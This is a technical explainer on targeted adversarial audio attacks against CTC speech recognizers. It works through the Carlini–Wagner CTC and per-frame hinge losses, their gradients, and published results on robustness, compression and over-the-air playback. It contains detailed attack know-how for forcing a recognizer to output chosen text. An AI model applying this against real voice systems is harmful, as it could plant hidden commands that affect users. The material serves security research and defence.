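In the two-frame recording that greedy decoding got wrong, the letter "a" has probability 0.4 and the blank has probability 0.6 in each frame. The target is the text "a".

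| Position in $\tilde t$ | After frame 1 | After frame 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (blank) | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| 2 (a) | 0.4 | 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.40 |
| 3 (blank) | 0 | 0.6 × (0 + 0.4) = 0.24 |

The probabilities in the last two positions add up to 0.64, so the loss is −ln 0.64, or about 0.446. The 0.36 in the first row is the probability of the alignment with two blanks, which doesn't count because it contains no letter.

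On real recordings these products soon become too small for a computer to store. A loss of 200 corresponds to a probability of about $10^{-87}$, far below the smallest number in single precision. Graves, in *Supervised Sequence Labelling with Recurrent Neural Networks*, recommends doing the whole recursion with logarithms, using the identity

$$\ln(a+b) = \ln a + \ln\!\big(1 + e^{\ln b - \ln a}\big).$$

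This is a numerical precaution in training, but it is necessary in an attack, because the network initially assigns the target almost no probability.

### The pull on each frame

A second recursion runs from the last frame to the first and gives $B_i(j)$, the total probability of all ways to complete the target from position $j$ after frame $i$. The product $F_i(j)\,B_i(j)$ is then the part of the target's probability that passes through position $j$ at frame $i$. Adding these products over every position that holds the symbol $k$, and dividing by the target's probability, gives

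$$q_i(k) = \frac{1}{P(t \mid x')} \sum_{j:\, \tilde t_j = k} F_i(j)\,B_i(j).$$

This is the posterior of the symbol, meaning the share of the target's total alignment probability that comes from alignments with $k$ at frame $i$.

The gradient needs nothing else. Every alignment with $k$ at frame $i$ contains the factor $p_i(k)$ exactly once, so the derivative of the target's probability with respect to $p_i(k)$ is the probability of those alignments divided by $p_i(k)$. After the logarithm and the softmax, what remains is, in Graves's derivation,

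$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial Z_i(k)} = p_i(k) - q_i(k),$$

where $Z_i(k)$ is the logit of symbol $k$ at frame $i$. The first term is what the network currently predicts there. The second is what it would predict if it knew that the text was the target. Descent raises every symbol that the target's alignments use more than the network does and lowers the rest.

In the two-frame example, two of the target's three alignments have an a in the first frame, with probabilities of 0.16 and 0.24. The posterior probability of an a in that frame is therefore 0.40/0.64 = 0.625, and the gradient is 0.4 − 0.625 = −0.225 for the letter's logit and 0.6 − 0.375 = +0.225 for the blank's. The second frame has the same values. Subtracting these gradients from the logits raises the letter's probability from 0.40 to 0.51 in both frames and lowers the loss from 0.446 to 0.273. An attacker can't set logits directly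 and has to backpropagate these gradients through the network to the audio samples.

In the next table, the letter's probability varies but is always the same in both frames. The last column shows how strongly the loss pushes up the letter's logit in each frame.

| Probability of a | Probability of the text "a" | CTC loss | Most probable text | Greedy output | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 6.2 | nothing | nothing | 0.50 |
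| 0.2 | 0.36 | 1.02 | nothing | nothing | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.446 | a | nothing | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.174 | a | a | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.010 | a | a | 0.009 |

Houdini fails in the case in the first row. Its push toward a target weakens as the target becomes less probable, while the CTC loss pushes hardest on improbable targets. Dividing by $P(t \mid x')$ makes the posteriors at each frame add up to 1, however small the target's probability is, so a frame in which the network gives nearly all its probability to a wrong symbol gets a push of nearly full strength. If the letter's probability were one in a million in both frames, the push would still be 0.50.

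The gradient also determines where in the recording the letters will go, so the attacker does not have to choose an alignment. If a letter's probability is 0.1 in the first frame and 0.001 in the second, the pushes are 0.89 and 0.009, about a hundred times stronger in the frame where the letter is already more probable. As the first frame's lead grows, so does its share of the posterior. The resulting alignment is not guaranteed to be the one that needs the quietest perturbation.

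### What a low loss guarantees, and what it doesn't

A target whose probability is above one half must be the most probable text. This corresponds to a loss below ln 2, or about 0.693, so the example's loss of 0.446 meets this condition.

Finding the most probable text is intractable in general, but not when the target has more than half the probability. Graves describes an exact method, prefix search, which always extends the prefix whose continuations have the largest total probability. It can take exponentially long in other cases, but here the continuations of each of the target's prefixes also total more than half, so the search extends only those prefixes and reaches the target one character at a time. Beam search is an approximation and has no such guarantee.

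Greedy decoding can miss a target that meets the condition. In the example, it returns nothing until the letter's probability passes 0.5, at which point the loss has fallen to 0.288. A language model in the decoder can also break the guarantee. If the target has probability 0.6 and a rival has 0.3, a decoder that gives the language model full weight will choose the rival whenever the language model assigns it more than twice the target's probability.

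In the other direction, the condition is far too strict. Carlini and Wagner plotted the CTC loss along a straight line from an original recording to a successful attack on it. The transcript matched the target only once the loss fell below 10. A loss of 10 is a probability of only about 1 in 22,000, but an attack can succeed at that probability because the rest is scattered over an enormous number of other texts. For example, a 40-character target with no double letters has only one alignment to 40 frames. If the right character has probability 0.78 in every frame, greedy decoding returns the target without error, even though the loss is 9.9. The threshold of 10 applies only to the recording in the plot, because the loss adds up over the sentence and the value at which an attack starts to work depends on the target's length and on how the remaining probability is spread.

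Carlini and Wagner state a weaker form of the guarantee: a CTC loss of zero means that the attack has succeeded, but an attack can also succeed at a positive loss. Strictly, this guarantees nothing, because a softmax gives every symbol some probability, so the loss never reaches zero. The bound at ln 2 makes the guarantee usable, though most successful attacks probably stop well above it. Their practical conclusion still holds. An attacker who minimizes the CTC loss gets a working attack that may be louder than necessary, and can tell when it has begun to work only by running the decoder and reading the transcript.

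### The attack, step by step

The attack needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the individual samples of the recording, and the feature extraction makes this gradient hard to compute. Some earlier attacks changed the features and then converted them back to sound. Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, point out that this limits the attacker, because the features discard part of the signal. Carlini and Wagner instead differentiated through the extraction, which researchers working on hidden voice commands had earlier found difficult.

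A later version of Carlini and Wagner's released code, adapted to a newer DeepSpeech and not identical to what they ran for the paper, rewrites DeepSpeech's feature extraction in a library that can compute gradients. From each sample it subtracts 0.97 times the previous one, which strengthens high frequencies. It cuts the result into overlapping windows of 512 samples, one every 320 samples, and takes the Fourier transform of each. Then it sums the energy in a set of frequency bands, takes logarithms, and applies a cosine transform that leaves 26 numbers per frame. Each of these operations has a derivative. The network takes 19 frames at a time as input, so a change to one sample affects at least 19 of its inputs, except near the ends of the clip, and the recurrent layers carry the effect further. This is a good reason to optimize the whole recording at once, as Carlini and Wagner did, rather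 than one frame at a time, as was done for the earlier hidden commands.

With the CTC loss as $\ell$, the attack minimizes the perturbation's energy plus $c$ times the loss, while capping the perturbation's peak at $\tau$. The optimizer is Adam, a form of gradient descent that scales each sample's step by running averages of its recent gradients. Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 5,000 steps and chose a learning rate of 10, so one step moves a sample by roughly 10 units on a scale from about −32,768 to 32,768.

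In the later version of the code, Carlini and Wagner decode the audio every ten steps and compare the transcript with the target. If the two match, they multiply the cap by 0.8, which lowers it by 1.9 dB. If the perturbation's peak is already below the cap, they first lower the cap to that peak. According to a comment in the code, a factor closer to 1 gives a better result but takes longer. This version also leaves the energy penalty off by default, so only the cap keeps the perturbation quiet.

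The optimizer works with fractional sample values, but the finished audio file stores whole numbers, and rounding can undo the attack. Carlini and Wagner added Gaussian noise to the recording during optimization so that the perturbation could not depend on exact values. Their slides list this along with several other adjustments to the basic method.

### A thousand pairs, no failures

Carlini and Wagner tested the attack on the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of sentences read by volunteers. For each clip, they randomly chose ten wrong transcripts that the clip could produce. A two-second clip, for example, has 100 frames, so a 120-character transcript would have no possible alignment and the loss would be infinite.

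The attack succeeded on all 1,000 pairs, with every character right. The mean distortion was −31 dB, which puts the perturbation's peak at 2.8% of the recording's. The 95% interval runs from −15 dB to −45 dB, or from 18% of the recording's peak down to 0.6%. The abstract's claim that the altered audio is "over 99.9% similar" fits the mean if one compares squared peaks (0.08%), but not the louder end of the interval, where the same comparison gives 3% at −15 dB. Carlini and Wagner call the perturbation nearly inaudible but report no listening test. Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger (2022), in *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, write that a listener could hear the noise in many cases.

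One attack took about an hour on a single Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card. Running ten at once cut the time per attack to a few minutes, although each then needed some individual fine-tuning.

The method also works on recordings with no speech in them. Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech transcribe five-second clips of classical music as sentences from Common Voice, using 20,000 steps instead of 5,000. The mean distortion was −20 dB, which they call slightly larger than for speech recordings. The difference is 11 dB, which means a peak three and a half times as high relative to the recording. One of their published samples is made from four seconds of a Bach cello suite, in which DeepSpeech detects no words. After the attack, DeepSpeech transcribes the clip as "speech can be embedded in music".

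### The same attack in other hands

The attack's designers reported a perfect score on one recognizer, but it is unclear how much that result depended on their tuning. Markert and colleagues reran the attack with 1,000 steps on a newer version of DeepSpeech, in English and in German. In each language they tried 40 cases for each of four kinds of target: about the same length as the original, 50% longer, half as long, and the original with a single negating word inserted. The attack succeeded in 159 of 160 cases in each language, and both failures were among the longer targets.

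Attacks on the German recognizer succeeded in fewer steps in all four experiments. Markert and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because German spelling matches its sound more closely. But they had trained the German recognizer on about 160 hours of speech, while the English one was trained on 1,000, so the recognizers differed in more than language. They call for more work on how a recognizer's accuracy affects its vulnerability.

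Szurley and Kolter trained their own copy of DeepSpeech and decoded greedily. They minimized the CTC loss while limiting the perturbation's energy, and the model transcribed all 100 LibriSpeech clips they tried as "open the door". A single short phrase is an easier test than a thousand different pairs. Their more useful result came from adding a penalty that weights each frequency of the perturbation by how well the original sound masks it from human ears. All 100 attacks still worked, but the SNR fell from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, so the perturbation had more energy. Yet the score from PESQ, which estimates how a listener would rate speech quality on a scale up to 4.5, rose from 3.3 to 4.0. By that estimate the louder perturbation was less noticeable, so a difference of a few decibels between two attacks is weak evidence of which one a listener would notice more.

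The attack also works on recognizers newer than DeepSpeech. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, ran it on recognizers built from wav2vec 2.0, a much larger network that learns from unlabelled speech before it is trained with the CTC loss. They made three versions, each trained with a different number format, and attacked 100 LibriSpeech clips on each for 4,000 steps, with a different target for every clip. In all 300 attacks, the output matched the target exactly. *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack* (2025) still uses the original pairing of squared error and CTC loss on DeepSpeech, to study whether such perturbations also change whose voice a speaker-recognition system detects.

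### Easily broken

Carlini and Wagner found that adding random noise to each sample of a recording made with the basic attack destroys the target transcript, even when the noise is too faint to change the transcript of an ordinary recording. The shrinking cap makes this likely because it leaves the final recording just inside the region where the recognizer outputs the target.

An attacker can make a perturbation somewhat more robust by making it louder. To withstand noise at −30 dB, Carlini and Wagner optimized the perturbation over many random samples of the noise and aimed to reach the target with a margin to spare, which made the perturbation about 10 dB louder. Surviving MP3 compression required an increase of about 15 dB. Compression has no useful gradient, so they ran the real compressor when computing the loss and treated it as leaving the audio unchanged when computing the gradient.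 They write that single steps computed this way are probably wrong, but that the errors average out. For a perturbation at a typical −31 dB, these increases would bring its peak to about 9% and 16% of the recording's peak.

Pizarro and colleagues found that rounding in the recognizer can break an attack. They made perturbations for a recognizer that computes with 32-bit numbers, then ran the same recognizer in BF16, a 16-bit format that covers the same range with far fewer digits. Of the 100 perturbations that had produced the target text exactly, 83 no longer did. Most of the attacker's words still appeared in the output, which had a WER of 26% against the target. The change of format barely affected ordinary recordings, with a WER of 2.04% in one format and 2.05% in the other.

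One proposed defence switches formats at random, which stops an attacker who doesn't know about it. When Pizarro and colleagues minimized the average loss over all three formats on German recordings, every attack succeeded again, with perturbations only about 1 to 2.4 dB louder than the ordinary attack's.

Playing the recording through a loudspeaker is a harder test, and the 2018 attack fails it. Carlini and Wagner therefore considered the attack a limited threat in the real world. A year later, Szurley and Kolter reported attacks that work over the air, which they made by running the audio through a simulated room during the optimization.

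*Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) shows that this is still far from a dependable attack on a more recent recognizer. Protopopov summed the CTC loss over more than 700 simulated rooms, shifted the audio by random amounts, filtered it to imitate a small loudspeaker and a microphone, and penalized any part of the perturbation that the original sound does not mask. The best result was an exact match in four of ten playings of one file. That file took 11.5 hours to make, and the perturbation was still audible as noise. Without the simulated rooms, no playing succeeded.

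Protopopov was surprised that a stronger masking penalty made the attack more reliable as well as quieter. The file made with the penalty produced an exact match four times, and the file made without it never did. But the procedure raises the penalty only after the attack has succeeded in every simulated room, so the file with the penalty was also optimized for more than ten times as long. Minimizing the CTC loss keeps making the target transcript more probable even after the recognizer outputs it correctly, so the extra hours of optimization may have improved reliability more than the masking did.

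## The per-frame hinge loss on a fixed alignment, 2018

In the paper that introduced the CTC attack, Carlini and Wagner also describe a defect in it. Suppose the target is "ABCD" and the recognizer already outputs "ABCX". Only the X has to change, but gradient descent on the CTC loss also makes the A more "A"-like. They therefore designed a second loss that ignores a frame once the desired symbol has the highest score there. This lowered the mean distortion from −31 dB to −38 dB, though only for a recognizer that decodes greedily.

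### Effort spent on letters that are already right

The defect follows from the gradient of the CTC loss, which at each frame is the network's prediction minus the posterior of the target's alignments. Li and Wang (2019), in *Reinterpreting CTC Training as Iterative Fitting*, point out that a cross-entropy loss at every frame has the same gradient if the posterior is used as the label and recomputed after each step. *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026) uses the same identity. Like cross-entropy on an image classifier, the CTC loss therefore has a gradient that never quite reaches zero.

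Suppose "ABCD" has to fit into four frames. Only one alignment is possible, so the posterior of the desired letter is 1 in every frame, and the CTC loss pushes up that letter's logit by 1 minus its current probability. The last column gives the push from a hinge loss on the logits.

| Frame | Desired letter | Its probability | Strongest rival's probability | Push from CTC loss | Push from hinge loss |
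|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | C | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 4 | D | 0.30 | 0.60 (the X) | 0.70 | 1 |

The CTC loss applies a combined push of 0.75 to the three frames that are already right, more than the 0.70 it applies to the one wrong frame. Suppose the attack raises the probability of D to 0.50 and lowers that of X to 0.40. Greedy decoding then returns "ABCD", and the push from the hinge loss drops to zero. The CTC loss has only fallen from 2.13 to 1.62, and its total push from 1.45 to 1.25.

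Making the A clearer always increases the perturbation's size as measured by energy, but not necessarily as measured by peak, because the perturbation near the D may be louder anyway. The peak rises mainly where the two letters depend on the same samples, since a sample changed to make the A clearer can't also be changed freely to make the D clearer. This must be common in DeepSpeech, because each sample affects the input at 19 or more frames.

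### The hinge, and a sign error in print

The remedy is to apply the hinge loss from image attacks to each frame separately. Fix an alignment $\pi$ that collapses to the target, and write $Z_i(k)$ for the logit of symbol $k$ at frame $i$. The loss at that frame, and the loss for the whole recording, are

$$h_i(x') = \max\Big(\max_{k \ne \pi_i} Z_i(k) - Z_i(\pi_i),\; 0\Big), \qquad L(x', \pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i(x').$$

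Each frame's term is the log-probability of the most likely wrong symbol minus that of the desired symbol, or zero if the desired symbol is more likely. In the first state of the example, frame 4 contributes ln(0.60/0.30), or 0.69, and the other frames contribute zero.

The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, as

$$\ell(y, t) = \max\Big(y_t - \max_{t' \ne t} y_{t'},\; 0\Big).$$

This formula penalizes a frame when the desired symbol is already the most probable. With the probabilities in the table, it gives 0.85, 0.70 and 0.20 for the first three frames and zero for the fourth. Minimizing it would make the A, the B and the C less probable until each tied with a rival, and would leave the X in place. In the sentence after the formula, Carlini and Wagner describe the reverse, saying that once the desired symbol is the most probable, making it more so doesn't reduce the loss further.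 The published IEEE version has the same formula, but it is almost certainly a misprint, because an attack that minimized the printed loss could not have produced their results.

It is less clear whether they computed the hinge from probabilities or logits. They define it on the network's output probabilities but later call it "logit-based". On images, hinges on probabilities often failed when the target's probability was tiny. The choice probably matters less here, because the hinge attack starts from a recording that already works. If a frame later becomes wrong, it first passes through a tie, where neither of the two leading probabilities is likely to be tiny.

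### Starting from a finished attack

The hinge loss requires the attacker to choose an alignment, which the CTC loss does not. There are far too many possible alignments to run the attack on each one and keep the quietest result, so Carlini and Wagner take the alignment from an attack that has already succeeded.

They first run the CTC attack, which gives an altered recording $x_0$. At each frame of $x_0$ they take the most probable symbol, and this string of symbols becomes the fixed alignment $\pi$. Then they resume the descent from the existing perturbation, $\delta = x_0 - x$, with a new objective:

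$$\text{minimize } \|\delta\|_2^2 + \sum_i c_i \, h_i(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that } \text{dB}_x(\delta) < \tau.$$

At the start of this second step the hinge loss is exactly zero, because $\pi$ consists of the symbols that already score highest in each frame. Only the energy term has a nonzero gradient, so the perturbation shrinks until another symbol overtakes the desired one in some frame. The hinge loss for that frame then becomes positive, and its gradient favors the desired symbol again. The CTC loss alone produced the target transcript in the first step, and the hinge loss only preserves it while the perturbation gets quieter.

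This works only if the first step succeeds against greedy decoding. In the two-frame recording from the earlier sections, "a" is the most probable text, but the blank is the most probable symbol in both frames. An attacker who took the alignment from that recording would make the empty text the target of the second step.

The weights $c_i$ are a further refinement. Some characters are harder to produce than others, and a single constant has to be large enough for the hardest one. A simplified case shows how far the weights can differ. Suppose that two frames respond to separate parts of the perturbation, and that in both the desired symbol trails by $m = 2$ logits. Let $s$ be the amount by which one unit of perturbation closes the gap. Closing it takes a perturbation of size $m/s$, where the energy term has a slope of $2m/s$. The hinge pulls the other way with a slope of $c_i s$, so the weight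 has to be at least

$$c_i \ge \frac{2m}{s^2}.$$

For a frame with $s = 1$ the minimum weight is 4. For a frame that responds a quarter as strongly it is 64.

In this simplified case, using 64 for both frames would not change the best solution, because a hinge that is zero stays zero whatever its weight. But during the descent, whenever the easy frame's hinge rises above zero, too large a weight makes it overwhelm the energy term, and the next steps overshoot the boundary. Separate weights avoid some of this, but Carlini and Wagner give no rule for choosing them, and a five-second clip needs 250. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack*, object to the work of finding the weights, the need to start from a finished attack, and the restriction to greedy decoding.

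The alignment from the first step may not be the best one either. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) offers some evidence that the choice of alignment matters. Its attack, on a recognizer whose network scores short units of speech called states, also had to assign one of the target's states to every frame. At first it divided the recording equally among those states. It then switched to forced alignment, which uses the recognizer to find where a given text best fits the audio. The switch lowered the word error rate against the target in every setting except one, where the rate was very high with both alignments.

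An alignment taken from a CTC attack should be better than an equal division, because the CTC loss pushes each letter hardest where it is already most probable. But the attack fixes this alignment while the perturbation is still relatively loud, and the second step can't move a letter by even one frame. Most entries in the alignment are probably blanks. Li and Wang describe how networks trained with CTC tend to output each letter as a brief spike between stretches of confident blanks. The hinge loss has to keep those blanks in place as well as the letters, because one stray letter would make the transcript wrong.

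### What a loss of zero guarantees

Unlike the CTC loss, the hinge loss can reach zero, and when it does, greedy decoding outputs the target, provided that no two symbols tie for the highest logit in any frame. No term of the sum is negative, so if $L(x', \pi) = 0$, every term is zero. No symbol then has a higher logit than $\pi_i$ at any frame $i$, and since there are no ties, $\pi_i$ has the highest logit. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so $\pi_i$ is also the most probable symbol. Greedy decoding therefore picks the alignment $\pi$, which collapses to the target. The same argument holds if the terms are weighted, as long as every weight is positive.

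An attack can succeed while this loss is still positive, because other alignments collapse to the same text. Suppose a recording has two frames, the target is "a", and the fixed alignment is "a" followed by a blank. The network gives the blank a probability of 0.9 in the first frame and "a" a probability of 0.9 in the second, with 0.1 left for the other symbol each time. Greedy decoding picks a blank and then "a", and returns the target. But in both frames the log-probability of the symbol required by the alignment is ln 9 below that of the other symbol, so the loss is 2 ln 9, or about 4.39. Further descent would move the letter one frame earlier for no benefit.

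An attacker could restore the converse by using the lowest hinge loss over all alignments of the target. This does not require listing them. The forward recursion for the CTC loss works again if minima replace its sums and sums replace its products. Let $h_i(k)$ be the hinge at frame $i$ with $k$ as the desired symbol, and let $\tilde t$ be the target with blanks inserted. Then

$$D_i(j) = h_i(\tilde t_j) + \min\big[D_{i-1}(j),\; D_{i-1}(j-1),\; D_{i-1}(j-2)\big],$$

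where the last term is available only when the CTC recursion allows the same skip. The smaller of the last two entries at frame $N$ is zero exactly when greedy decoding returns the target, ties aside. Carlini and Wagner call trying all alignments computationally prohibitive. That is true of running a separate attack for each, which is what finding the quietest result would take, but finding the alignment with the lowest loss at the current step is cheap. A letter could then move to a neighbouring frame whenever that made the attack easier.

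A hinge loss of zero does not guarantee that beam search will return the target. In the earlier recording, the blank is the most probable symbol in both frames, although "a" is the more probable text. If the target is the empty text, the hinge loss is zero and greedy decoding returns the target. A beam search that keeps both candidates returns "a" because it compares the texts' total probabilities over whole alignments, whereas the hinge loss only compares symbols within a single frame.

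A large enough margin would close this gap. If the desired symbol leads by 9.3 logits in each of the 250 frames of a five-second clip, and the recognizer has 29 symbols, the fixed alignment has a probability above one half. The correct beginning of the text then has more than half of the probability at every frame, so a beam search without a language model can't discard it. But a lead that large in every frame would require much of the extra perturbation that the hinge loss is meant to avoid.

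DeepSpeech normally decodes with a beam search of 500 candidates, according to *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018). The paper presents an attack that does not need the recognizer's parameters and tests it on DeepSpeech with greedy decoding instead, as Carlini and Wagner did.

### Seven decibels quieter

Carlini and Wagner repeated their evaluation on the same 100 Common Voice clips. Mean distortion fell from −31 dB to −38 dB, which lowers the perturbation's peak by a factor of 2.2. They note that the effect is smaller in audio than on images, where they had reported a factor of three between the best and worst losses.

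Against beam search, the quieter recordings often produced text closer to the target than to the original sentence. Those attacks still failed by the paper's standard, which required an exact match.

The 7 dB gain comes from the whole procedure, and the hinge may account for only part of it. The second step optimizes a finished attack further, so some of the gain could come from the extra iterations. Carlini and Wagner don't report a run that continues the CTC attack for just as long, which would test this. They also don't report a run with the hinge and a single constant, which would show what the separate weights add. They introduce the restriction to greedy decoding together with the new loss, so if the −31 dB recordings also had to work against beam search, part of the difference comes from the hinge attack's easier task.

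### Fifty characters a second, and none

Carlini and Wagner also used hinge losses at two extremes, where the attacker doesn't need an earlier attack to supply an alignment.

DeepSpeech uses 50 frames a second, so it can output at most 50 characters per second. At that rate every frame has to produce its own character, and the only alignment is the text itself. The text can't contain a double letter, because no frame is left for the blank between the two letters. The attack worked at this maximum rate, with a mean distortion of −18 dB. A five-second clip can therefore produce a 250-character transcript, several times as much as a person would normally say in that time.

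These perturbations are 20 dB louder than those of the ordinary hinge attack, so their peak amplitude is ten times as high. Carlini and Wagner had found that, with the CTC loss, each extra character in the target added about 0.1 dB. At that rate, going from a 60-character sentence to 250 characters would add 19 dB, which is close to the observed difference, although this extrapolates their figure far beyond ordinary sentences. The extra loudness also makes sense because a CTC network normally outputs blanks between letters, and here the attack has to replace every one of them.

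This setting would have been ideal for comparing the two losses. With a single alignment, the CTC loss is the sum of the cross-entropies at each frame, so any difference in results between it and the hinge loss would be due to the shape of the loss, not the choice of alignment. Carlini and Wagner give only one distortion figure for this setting.

At the other extreme, the attacker wants the recognizer to transcribe nothing. The CTC loss with an empty target already achieves this, but the empty text has only one alignment, in which every frame is a blank. Carlini and Wagner got slightly better results by also accepting a transcript that consists only of spaces. Each frame then has two acceptable symbols, the blank and the space. Writing $S$ for this pair, the loss is

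$$L_{\text{silence}}(x') = \sum_i \max\Big(\max_{k \notin S} Z_i(k) - \max_{k \in S} Z_i(k),\; 0\Big).$$

Both published versions again have the terms in the wrong order. With the order corrected, this loss has both properties an attack loss should have. Except in ties, it is zero exactly when greedy decoding returns only spaces or no text, because every string of blanks and spaces counts as a success.

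The easiest task was making the network transcribe speech as silence, which Carlini and Wagner could do to any phrase with a distortion below −45 dB. The network already outputs blanks for most frames, so the attacker only has to change the frames where it outputs letters.

| Target | Loss | Mean distortion | Perturbation's peak as a share of the recording's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different sentence | CTC | −31 dB | 2.8% |
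| A different sentence | Hinge on a fixed alignment | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| 50 characters per second | Hinge, only one alignment | −18 dB | 12.6% |
| Silence | Hinge on blank or space | below −45 dB (not given as a mean) | under 0.6% |

Carlini and Wagner use the silence result to explain why longer recordings are easier to attack. A long recording contains many sounds, so the attacker can silence the ones that don't fit and keep a sequence close to the target. In a short recording, the attacker has to create characters that have no matching sounds in the audio.

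### The released code and later practice

The version of the attack that most people could easily run does not include the hinge loss. This later version of Carlini and Wagner's code supports only the CTC loss "for now", according to a comment in its main script. The script passes CTC to the attack as a fixed value, with no option to change it. It can start from an existing altered recording, as the second step would need to. The attack checks whether the loss is CTC before it records a success and lowers the cap, which suggests that an earlier version offered another loss.

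Carlini and Wagner may still have released the hinge loss. They warn in the instructions that the current code is not what they used for the paper, and they direct anyone who wants to reproduce the results to an older version. They kept that warning when they updated the code for DeepSpeech 0.9.3, and the example commands there still have no setting for the loss.

Carlini and Wagner give the hinge loss no more prominence in their slides or on their project page. The slides present the CTC loss and omit the second step, and the project page describes only a loss "based on CTC Loss". The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks*, a 2018 magazine article, describes both steps and credits the second with making the perturbation inaudible.

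Later researchers who write about the "Carlini and Wagner attack" on speech often mean only the first step. *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising* (2021) and *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) both define it with the CTC loss. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) uses a general loss between the model's output and the target, plus the energy penalty, with no fixed alignment. These are only three papers, but anyone who compares a new attack or defence with this version is using the louder of the two 2018 attacks.

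The available code may be one reason. In *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples*, Dörr, Markert and colleagues (2020) chose to study two earlier attacks because both had extensive public code. They based their own attack on Carlini and Wagner's, which follows the gradient of the CTC loss.

Experiments by Dörr and colleagues also suggest a practical reason to prefer the CTC loss. When they added up to 800 samples of silence (a twentieth of a second) to the start of altered recordings, the transcript differed from the target by as many as 30 character edits. It recovered when the delay was a multiple of 320 samples, because DeepSpeech starts a new frame every 320 samples and such a delay leaves the division into frames unchanged. To make the attack less sensitive to delays, they shifted the recording by a random amount before each descent step. The CTC loss handles these shifts automatically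 because it sums over all alignments, so a letter may land one frame earlier or later. With a fixed alignment, the attacker would have to move the labels along with the audio, or the hinge loss would penalize correct transcripts whose letters had shifted by a frame.

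## Why speech had looked harder to attack than images

In July 2017, Cisse and colleagues judged targeted attacks much harder on speech recognizers than on the vision systems they had attacked. Six months later, Carlini and Wagner reported that every one of their targeted attacks on DeepSpeech had worked. The 2017 attack may have failed because it used the wrong loss or too weak an optimizer. Alternatively, speech may be harder to attack because every character has to be right at once, the attacker has to create sounds that the recording lacks, or feature extraction and recurrent layers make a recognizer respond less predictably to small changes. A poor loss and weak optimization explain the 2017 failure best, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show how much each contributed.

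### What the vision attacks had to achieve

For their 2017 comparison, Cisse and colleagues attacked a pose estimator, which locates a person's joints in a photograph, and a segmentation network, which labels every pixel. Unlike image classifiers, both produce structured outputs with many parts, as speech recognizers do, and Houdini worked on both. It made the pose estimator find a person lying down in a photograph of someone standing. So a structured output alone can't explain why speech looked harder to attack.

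The vision outputs have a simpler structure, though. A pose estimator computes a map of scores for each joint, and a segmentation network computes class scores for each pixel. The attacker can look up the score of any part of the target without summing over alignments or running a search at the end.

The vision attacks also got credit for partial success. A joint counted as correct if it landed within half a head's length of its target, and one of the paper's measures is the perturbation size at which half the joints are correct. One of the two published speech attempts would have passed a similar standard, because three of the five words in "a green thank saint frenzier" appear in the output.

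The targeted vision attacks did not depend on Houdini either. Making half the predicted joints match the target pose took an average pixel change of 0.0049 with Houdini and 0.0050 with the loss used to train the network. The Houdini paper reported no such comparison for targeted speech attacks, where the training loss was CTC, which later attacks used successfully.

### Two speech studies with little in common

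| | Cisse and colleagues | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizer | Similar to DeepSpeech 2, seven recurrent layers | DeepSpeech, one recurrent layer |
| Recordings | LibriSpeech audiobooks | Common Voice sentences |
| What the attacker changes | Probably the spectrogram | The waveform |
| Loss | Houdini | CTC loss |
| Limit on the perturbation | Not given for targeted trials | Loose at first, tighter after each success |
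| Steps | Repeated rounds, number not given | Up to 5,000 |
| Evidence | Two printed transcripts | 1,000 attacks |

Any of these differences could have affected the outcome. To isolate the effect of the loss, someone would have to run the CTC loss in the 2017 setup or Houdini in the 2018 setup with everything else unchanged, which neither paper reports doing.

### Was it the loss?

Speech recognizers don't provide a ready-made score for each sentence, so a targeted attack depends on a well-chosen loss. Houdini's gradient nearly vanishes when the target is improbable, which is consistent with the failures of 2017, while the CTC loss has its largest gradient in that case. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018), which attacks the text reader Tesseract, also describes Houdini as poorly suited to targeted attacks, but reports no experiment to support this.

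Programs that read text in images are a useful comparison because they take an image as input but produce the same kind of output as a speech recognizer. In *Adaptive Adversarial Attack on Scene Text Recognition*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2018) attacked a network that reads words in photographs using convolutional layers, recurrent layers and CTC. Their attack minimized the CTC loss plus the size of the change to the image, and each target was a common word of the same length as the original. When they searched over the constant that balances the two terms, every attack succeeded on all three test sets.

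Attacks succeeded slightly less often on Tesseract than on DeepSpeech, even though the targets were easier. The Tesseract attack turned words into antonyms that differ by a few letters, such as "presence" into "absence", and succeeded on 79% to 97% of them, depending on the font. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* suggests two reasons why text in images should be harder to attack than speech. Tesseract chooses among 110 characters instead of 26, and it rejects images that look too noisy, whereas speech recognizers have to cope with noise. But it rejected fewer than 1% of the altered words in this test, so rejections explain few of the failures. The attack used one fixed constant and 1,000 steps, and a longer search might have eliminated the difference.

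These results suggest that an attacker using the CTC loss can control a sequence of characters about as reliably in sound as in images. They support the view that the loss function made speech look harder to attack in 2017, but they don't include a test of Houdini.

### Was it the optimizer?

Carlini and Wagner tested how far an attacker gets with a single step. They computed the direction of the fast gradient sign method once, at the original recording, and plotted the CTC loss along it. For comparison, they also plotted the loss along the straight line to a successful perturbation that they had found iteratively. Close to the recording, the loss fell faster along the single-step direction, but it then leveled off, while along the other line it kept falling until the attack worked.

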